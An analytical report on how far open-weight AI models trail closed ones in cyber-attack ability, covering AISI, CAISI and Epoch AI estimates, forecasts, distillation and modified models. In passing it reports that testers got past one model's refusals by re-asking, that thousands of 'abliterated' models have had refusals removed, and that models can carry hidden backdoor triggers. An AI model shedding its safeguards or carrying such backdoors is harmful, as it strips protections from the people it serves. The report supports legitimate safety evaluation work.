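Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, exploiting a website or breaking a cipher. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with at least three years' experience and 8 an expert with at least ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI's full suite has grown to 96 tasks, but AISI used only the 70 that allow comparison with earlier results. When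 it reran the comparison on all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both of those models had come out four months earlier, in February. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range from the Kimi K3 test. It has about 20 simulated machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats this comparison as weaker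 evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges to test on.

V4 Pro did worse on the range than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. V4 Pro's lag on the range is therefore probably more than seven months by AISI's method, but AISI's summary gives a lag of four to seven months for the two models together.

AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. This rests on two models, a small sample for a trend, and the old and new ranges overlap. The 2025 estimate is also uncertain, since AISI's own *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the gap at four to eight months, using outside data on general ability.

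AISI warned against applying the result outside cyber, and it thought it had slightly underestimated the open models. Refusals hardly affected the scores. V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

### Comparing costs

At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, which also got the least far. The short tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved give a fairer comparison, and on those V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper.

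CAISI found a much smaller cost difference. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. Much of the contrast with AISI's result comes from the choice of comparison model. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model with an ability score of 749, whereas AISI had compared V4 Pro with one of Anthropic's largest models. CAISI's figure is more useful to a company choosing between cheap models of similar ability. AISI's shows how much the price of a given hacking ability fell in five months, which matters more to defenders.

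CAISI's comparison also shows that list prices are a poor guide to total cost. V4 Pro charged more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) but only about a fifth as much for input the system had already stored. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so stored input can make up most of the bill.

### Epoch AI's estimate of general ability

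Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also uses item response theory. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index estimates one difficulty for each benchmark, whereas CAISI estimates one for each task.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest index score and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples. This rule is lenient, since an open model could lose in nine out of ten samples and still pass. If Epoch AI had required the open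 model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average gap would have been six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on the index. It passed GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out in August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out in November, five months before K2.6. However, the margins of error on K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the 5% rule could treat them as level and shorten the gap.

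A third calculation from the index divides the average gap in points by the speed at which the frontier rises. The best open model was on average 8 points below the best closed one, and Epoch AI has found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, which makes the gap about seven months. The same index can therefore yield four, six or seven months, depending on how one converts points into time.

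The index depends on public benchmark results. V4 Pro, the model CAISI tested, did not yet have a score when Epoch AI published, so the four-month average does not include it. Epoch AI thought its figure might be too low, partly because of the private-benchmark problem and partly because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points, so the gap had grown slightly on this measure, while it was shrinking on AISI's measure of cyber ability.

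### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 makes it possible to set the two institutes side by side on one model.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model it equalled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks, four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
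| UK AISI, July | V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best available each day | Many benchmarks, mostly public | Varies | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |

The two institutes used different cyber tests but identified the same closed model as the match. The difference between "eight months" and "four months" in the headlines therefore came largely from comparing V4 Pro's general ability with GLM-5.2's cyber ability. Gaps also vary across other domains. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

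Tests within a single domain can also disagree. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and placed Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. That is closer to AISI's result on the range than to its result on short tasks.

#### Benchmarks that change

CAISI's overall figure fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 may be the better model, but the tests also changed, so the two figures don't cleanly measure a trend. The July suite left out abstract reasoning, the domain in which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most, and added ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark in which models try to build working attacks from known browser flaws.

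Keeping the same tests causes a different problem. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to use one set of benchmarks for models of all dates, since "every benchmark is a product of a particular era". Old tests become too easy to separate new models, and older models may score close to zero on new tests. Item response theory partly solves this by using models that took both an old test and a new one to link the two. AISI kept its 70 tasks for continuity.

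Artificial Analysis has repeatedly revised its main index, and a revision alone can change the gap between open and closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that, in data to 1 September 2026, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 18 points, scoring 47 to the leader's 65. In between, Anthropic had released stronger models and Artificial Analysis had altered its tests, so the change in the gap doesn't show how much further behind the models fell.

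Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoided the problem by using a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day a public closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Most other leading releases since 2024 had been two to six months behind.

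#### Trend lines and nearest matches

A nearest match depends on when companies happened to release particular models. Suppose V4 Pro had scored 999, the same as Opus 4.6. Counting from Opus 4.6's release would put it two and a half months behind. But a straight line drawn from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 passes 999 in late November 2025, which would put V4 Pro almost five months behind. Opus 4.6 falls below that line because the frontier rose faster in spring 2026 than it had over the winter. A trend line smooths out such irregularities, but this also hides the sudden jumps that defenders most want to know about.

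Nearest matches have another weakness, which *How far behind are open models?* compares to the winner's curse in auctions. Test scores depend partly on luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than others to have a score raised by luck. Benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of an early lucky result and makes the gap look longer than it is.

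The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days at its release to 93 days by 3 December, though the model had not changed. AISI measured gaps at release, when they are shortest, while Epoch AI averaged over every day, including weeks when no new open model appeared.

#### Which models belong in the comparison

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, but that open models trailed closed ones by only three months over most of that period. American companies published some of the strongest open models in those years. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, by Raschka's count. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate for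 China is close to CAISI's eight, so the two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest.

The leading open models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, and the two comparisons then became more alike. On 3 December, Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than the leading Chinese one.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months. It used data on task horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla's technology chief described the study as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the estimate applies to models on rented services. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower than the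 top model, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points lower. The gap is longer for an attacker who has to use private hardware instead of a hosting company.

None of these comparisons include closed models that only their developers can use, as Raschka and Epoch AI both note. Leaving them out makes the gap between open models and what closed developers can build look smaller than it is, though this matters less for defenders, who can only prepare with models they have access to.

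#### Whether the gap is closing

CAISI's May evaluation reported a steady lead of eight months, while AISI's July study reported a narrowing lead in cyber. Both can be right, since AISI explicitly limited its claim to cyber. Mozilla's fit also suggests the lead is narrowing, with the task horizon of open models doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months.

The gap in months can also be short when the difference in ability is large. GLM-5.2 equalled a closed model that was only four months old, but in those four months Anthropic had released Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 and Mythos Preview at 57. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The matching method shows a jump by closed models only after an open model has caught up or has gone unusually long without catching up.

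*How far behind are open models?* separates a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. OpenAI's o1-preview reached a certain level in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached it 4.3 months later. That 4.3 months is both how far behind DeepSeek was in January 2025 and how long defenders had, from September 2024, before an open model caught up. AISI's four months is the backward-looking gap from GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Defenders preparing for Mythos Preview need the forward-looking gap, which nobody could measure in July 2026 because no open-weight model had yet reached Mythos Preview's level.

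## How well the gap predicts the next open-weight release

In the summer of 2026 no open-weight model had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, but several people had already predicted when one would. The simplest way to estimate the date is to take the month when a closed model reached some ability and add the gap that testers measured between earlier closed and open-weight models.

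### The calculation and its assumptions

With *c* for a level of ability and L for the gap in months, the forecast is:

T_open(c) = T_closed(c) + L

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. UK AISI's gap of four to seven months implies that an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. CAISI's gap of eight months, which describes general ability, implies December.

The formula assumes that open-weight models repeat the progress of closed models L months later. This holds only if conditions stay as they were when testers measured L. Open developers have to keep improving as fast as closed developers did a few months earlier, including any sudden jumps. They need similar training methods and similar access to computing power and closed models' outputs. Someone also has to keep publishing the weights of the best models.

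If closed models have just improved sharply, it may be safer to predict from how fast open models improve. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 460 points below GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If open-weight models gained 54 points a month, as the American frontier had been, they would reach GPT-5.5's level in eight and a half months, in early January 2027. At 40 points a month they would reach it in April 2027, and at 80 in mid-October 2026. The last two rates are invented to show how much the date depends on the rate of improvement, which testers have measured over only a handful of releases.

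Most published forecasts of when another model will match Mythos fall close to its release date plus the gap. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu AI (Z.ai) told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. It also reports a later forecast, February 2027, from the American think tank IAPS. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* had cited a seven-month lag for Chinese models, which would put a match in November, about three months before the February forecast.

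Sentinel, a forecasting group, asked its forecasters the question in April. Their average answer was 15 December 2026, according to a reader who quoted it on the group's blog, and their 90% range was May 2026 to May 2028. That range is two years wide, while AISI's is three months wide. AISI's range describes how far behind two particular models were, so it leaves out the chance that the pattern changes.

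The same reader pointed out that Sentinel had since given a 73% chance of a "Fable-level" Chinese model by March 2027, defined as a score of at least 160 on Epoch AI's index, and asked whether this was an easier target than "Mythos-level". Nobody can tell afterwards whether such a forecast came true unless it includes a named test and a pass mark.

### The releases of 2025

CAISI's published record starts with its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found them behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In December 2025 CAISI added an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November. The scores below are percentages. CVE-Bench and Cybench are hacking tests, and the other two are software and mathematics tests that were also run on V4 Pro.

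| Model | Released | CVE-Bench | Cybench | SWE-Bench Verified | OTIS-AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | January 2025 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | May 2025 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss (open) | August 2025 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | August 2025 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 | 77.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | November 2025 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 | 84.3 |
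| Anthropic Opus 4 (closed) | May 2025 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 91.9 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That fits the results on Cybench, where the two models tied, and on software repair, where K2 Thinking scored one point higher, but it understates K2 Thinking's 14-point gain on CVE-Bench.

A straight line through the January and August scores of DeepSeek's models, extended to November, predicts about 40% on CVE-Bench, 48% on Cybench and 65% on SWE-Bench Verified. K2 Thinking scored 51%, 40% and 56%, so the forecast missed by about ten points each time, too low on CVE-Bench and too high on the other two. The best open-weight Cybench score in the table did not rise, because gpt-oss had already reached 49.5% in August. The next large release, V4 Pro, scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified in April 2026,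 18 points above K2 Thinking.

The gap predicted K2 Thinking's results better than the trend line did. K2 Thinking trailed Opus 4, which was more than five months older, on both hacking tests and on software repair. This is consistent with the gap of six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But the mathematics scores were much closer, and on another contest, SMT 2025, K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% only three months after GPT-5's release.

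Broad averages seem easier to predict than scores on single tests. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, which pools many benchmarks, fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. But a defender usually cares about one kind of attack, and results on other tests won't offset a surprise there.

### What the institutes found in Kimi K3

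Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, three months after the jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and gave an early indication of whether open-weight models would follow. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment of 23 July used two tests. The percentages given here for one of its charts come from The Decoder.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
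| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step cyber range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of the range | Not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on flaws found after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to TechInformed, the benchmark grades progress across 16 capabilities. The first is reaching the faulty code, and later ones include crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and redirecting the program. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code and take over the target.

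Under this grading, K3 could score 32% without finishing a single attack. Its 41 failures are fairly strong evidence that it had almost no ability to gain full control under these conditions. A model that could gain full control on 7% of such tasks would have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 41 tries.

K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less secure. GLM-5.2 scored 24 on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21 when CAISI tested it two weeks earlier, so one model's score can vary by about three points between tests. K3 was eight points ahead, and its better result on the range also supports ranking it above GLM-5.2.

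Moonshot's hosting allowed only a selective set of tests of K3, which did not include the 70 short tasks behind most of AISI's estimate. AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. The July assessment gave no gap in months. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it also didn't name the leading American models, so outsiders can't calculate the gap by looking up their release dates.

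The range was also easier than a real company network. Its designers had built in an attack path, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

### One model, several gaps

An outsider can still work out a gap for K3 by combining the joint assessment with older results, but the size of the gap depends on which result has to match.

One way to measure the gap is to count from the first closed model that completed the whole range. According to LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, no public model had done so as of March 2026. Mythos Preview did it in April, and K3 did it about three months later, in July.

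K3 looks further behind on average progress. It reached step 17, and its nearest match is Opus 4.6, which averaged 15.6 steps in AISI's March results. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so K3 was about five months behind by this measure.

There is no estimate of the gap for the hardest exploits. K3 gained full control on none of the 41 tasks, and the assessment does not identify an older closed model with the same result. The results show only that K3 was behind the leading American models, so the full length of the lag was not yet known.

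The comparison with Opus 4.6 depends on both models having had the same budget. LLM Wiki gives two averages for Opus 4.6, 15.6 steps with extended time and 9.8 without, but no token counts for either. K3 had the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt as the models in AISI's July study, so the higher average is probably the right one to use. Using the lower one would put K3 seven steps ahead of Opus 4.6 instead of one. The range itself may also have changed, since AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 14 hours in the March results and about 20 in July.

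The three-month figure depends heavily on luck. A model that completes the range 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Repeating the test could easily produce no completions, and the three-month gap would disappear. The average number of steps completed over ten runs is steadier, but the steps are not equal units of work. TechInformed notes that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so going from step 17 to step 28 is harder than going from step 6 to step 17.

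K3 looked even closer on general tests. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that it scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best closed American model. On ExploitBench it was 44 points behind. thezvi guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four, and warned that it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

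These figures suit different decisions. A small firm with a weakly defended network should probably count from the first full completion, since one success in ten can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. A browser maker needs to know when an open-weight model first gains full control of V8, which none had done in the institutes' tests as of July 2026.

### How the forecast would have done

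AISI's older gap of six to ten months can be used to check the method on cyber ability. Adding it to each closed model's release date shows how well it would have predicted open-weight releases, though outsiders could not have used it in advance because AISI kept the figure internal until July 2026.

| Closed model | Forecast for an open match | Test | Open model that matched it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
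| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May to September 2026 | Short cyber tasks | V4 Pro, April 2026 | One month early |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | May to September 2026 | Range, average steps | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Within the forecast |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | August to December 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nearly two months early |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | August to December 2026 | Range, average steps | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Under a month early |
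| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 | Range, one full completion | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Nearly three months early |

Four of the five matches came before the earliest date in the forecast. The matches are not independent, since all of them came from three open-weight models, and the last rests on a single successful run. But the errors were all in the dangerous direction, because a defender who trusted the forecast would have been late. If the gap is shrinking, any forecast made with last year's gap will predict matches too late.

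The order of events has been more dependable than the time between them. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, even as commentators kept describing China as catching up.

AISI's newer gap estimate implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. That period is over, but it is hard to say whether any model did. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and neither institute appears to have published a test of it.

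Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor on an internal cyber benchmark despite leaving cyber-related data out of its training. Nobody has independently verified this, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, put the model only a few points below Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on one key benchmark. That would be a match or better if the benchmark captures the difficult parts of hacking.

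Other evidence from the autumn is mixed. Barry placed GLM-5.3 level with closed models six to seven months older. But GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI in a November test by A Security, an Israeli company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, A Security built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have trained on them. It then ran each model inside the same system of four agents on the same 100 leads. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%.

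This task measures how well a model works through leads it has been given, which is much easier than building a browser exploit. The test included no Anthropic model. There was no gap left to forecast on this task, while the gap on ExploitBench was still wide in July. Nobody can properly score the August-to-November forecast until someone runs K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and the cyber range under the same conditions as K3.

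### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes that open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the usual schedule. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether they would. In one precedent, DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, in a little over four months. But the method behind a jump may be harder to copy next time, or need far more computing power.

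In December 2026 AISI reported another jump. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company with much stronger protection than the network K3 attacked, and AISI planted no attack path in it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

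If the gap is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, between January and April 2027. Nearly three of those months had passed when AISI published its results on 1 December. The forecast has to start from the closed model's release, so slow testing of that model leaves less time to prepare.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team watched the network. A fault in the simulated router also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. So the date would not mark when anyone with the weights could break into a well-run company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

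Zero Energy also shows why pass-or-fail tests give poor warning. Scores can stay at zero until one release solves everything, so a forecaster who looks only at full solutions would see no progress beforehand. Partial scores are more useful. Neither GLM-5.2 nor K3 gained full control on any ExploitBench task, but K3 got closer. If an open-weight model began redirecting programs reliably, that would be a reason to expect full control soon.

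### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would help explain why open-weight models follow closed ones at a fairly steady distance, since each new closed model provides material for the next open one. In July 2026 the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve K3. Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that several AI researchers doubted it was technically plausible. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sided with the government, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed to K3's success but doesn't come close to explaining all of it.

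The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but little about exploits. That would leave K3 close to closed models on ordinary tests but behind on ExploitBench, which matches its results. A simpler explanation is that the leading closed models had only recently become good at these exploits, so a model a few months behind would probably lack the skill however its developers had trained it. Developers can also create their own hacking exercises, so filtering closed models' answers does not rule out later gains.

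If The Decoder is right, no single gap applies to all abilities. Open-weight models would catch up quickly on abilities that closed developers sell in full and slowly on those they filter, including the abilities that worry governments most.

Closed developers have been trying to make distillation harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and that companies increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. The Information has reported that DeepSeek is now struggling with this. Tom's Hardware estimates that if these measures slow Chinese developers, the gap could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. A defender who planned around AISI's four months would then have prepared too early, which usually does less harm than preparing too late.

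### Chips and the size of models

Chinese developers also depend on scarce chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced processors. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware doesn't expect Chinese-made chips to ease the shortage much soon. It puts Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (quadrillion calculations a second) in a low-precision format, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models.

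*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage of computing power leaves the country roughly two years behind the United States. That is three times CAISI's largest measured gap. The founders may be exaggerating to win support, or judging by something other than test scores. They may also be right that the measured gap is short only because of other advantages, such as distillation, which their companies could lose.

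K3's gains may be hard to repeat. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2, and thezvi attributes many of its gains to that size. He expects it to be a while before Moonshot can take such a step again. Extrapolating the progress from GLM-5.2 to K3, about a month apart, to the next release would treat a one-off increase in size as the normal rate of improvement.

### Developers who stop publishing

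The forecast also fails if a Chinese developer builds the expected model but does not release its weights. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* suggested looking for two signs: closed releases from companies that had previously published their best model, and open-weight models with limits the government had required. Alibaba had already kept its top model closed for the first time in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and later kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed too. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* relays an argument that more companies will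 do the same because they cannot keep training expensive models and giving them away.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban sending abroad AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. In "A Closing Door on Open Weights?", CNAS saw a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke read the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the releases but had chosen not to.

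The releases so far support Thorbecke's reading. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that officials could have blocked V4, GLM-5.2 and K3, and so cannot have considered these models an unacceptable risk. K3.1 Pro's weights came out after the draft controls. Moonshot has said that it does not want its open weights to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, but it could still release a model that equals the best closed ones.

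Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to adopt a tiered system in which developers publish basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside China. The gap would then still predict ordinary releases fairly well, but not releases of the most dangerous models. For those, the formula would give only the earliest date at which a Chinese company could publish, and a forecaster would have to estimate separately whether the government would allow it.

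If Chinese companies stopped releasing open-weight models, the forecast would have to rely on the next-best publishers. By Raschka's count in December, the leading American open-weight model was about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Defenders would gain that time at first, but only until American developers caught up or Beijing changed its mind.

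## What a test says about modified versions of the model

A forecast of the next open-weight release doesn't cover modified versions of the current one. By the time a successor arrives, people will have fine-tuned, compressed and merged the current model, and the institutes that tested the original will have examined almost none of the resulting versions. Whether the original's test results still apply to these versions depends on what the test measured. People who modify a model can usually keep its abilities and often add to them. They can easily remove its refusals. They may also unknowingly pass on a bias or a backdoor, which is a hidden response triggered by a particular word or phrase.

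### Which models people modify

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face each month. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were based on Alibaba's Qwen models, up from 1% in January 2024. The share based on Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

Lambert and Brand identified derivatives by a label in which the uploader names the parent model. They excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies that someone had merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Their method also misses models whose makers omitted the label or never uploaded them, and it gives each family's share of derivatives, not the total number. There is a rough total for models whose refusals someone has removed, which people call "abliterated". CBS News reported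 in October 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under that search term, though some are probably copies of one another.

Modified models also account for a large share of downloads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models put through further large-scale training received 16%, and compressed models received 4%. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two modifications away from anything the original developer had tested.

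The institutes mostly test larger models than the ones people usually fine-tune. UK AISI picked GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because each might have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion weights made up about 75% of the downloads they tracked, and they attributed Qwen's lead in downloads mainly to its small models. A hobbyist is far more likely to fine-tune a model of that size than one as large as GLM-5.2. The institutes' tests therefore cover the most dangerous starting points, but probably only a small share of the modified models people use.

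### Why a test score is closer to a floor than a ceiling

If a model breaks into a test server, the tester knows that it can, but the tester learns much less if it fails. The model may lack the skill, or it may have needed a better prompt, another tool, more time or some extra training. Testers use elicitation to rule out the explanations other than lack of skill, but they can't rule out all of them, especially with a few weeks and a fixed budget. A score is therefore a lower bound. Anyone with the same weights can reach it by copying the testers' setup, and someone who tries harder may exceed it.

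A test result is a floor on what people can get out of the weights, but some modified versions may fall below it. Compressing a model too far may make it worse overall, and training it on one narrow task may make it worse at other tasks. Anyone who wants the full ability can still use the original files.

Anyone with an open-weight model can give it new tools or train it further. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning. It recommends judging a closed model by what it does as the provider runs it. An open-weight model would then count as dangerous at a lower test score than a closed one.

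How far someone can raise a model's abilities above the floor depends on their resources. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on software that others have published, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. An institute's standard test falls somewhere in this range. UK AISI thought it had slightly underestimated open-weight models, but it did not measure how much further training would have added, which can vary enormously from one ability to another.

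### OpenAI's search for the ceiling

OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make its gpt-oss model before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers played the part of a capable attacker. They assumed that this attacker had machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch.

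The team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. It then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. It compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and of three open-weight models that were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

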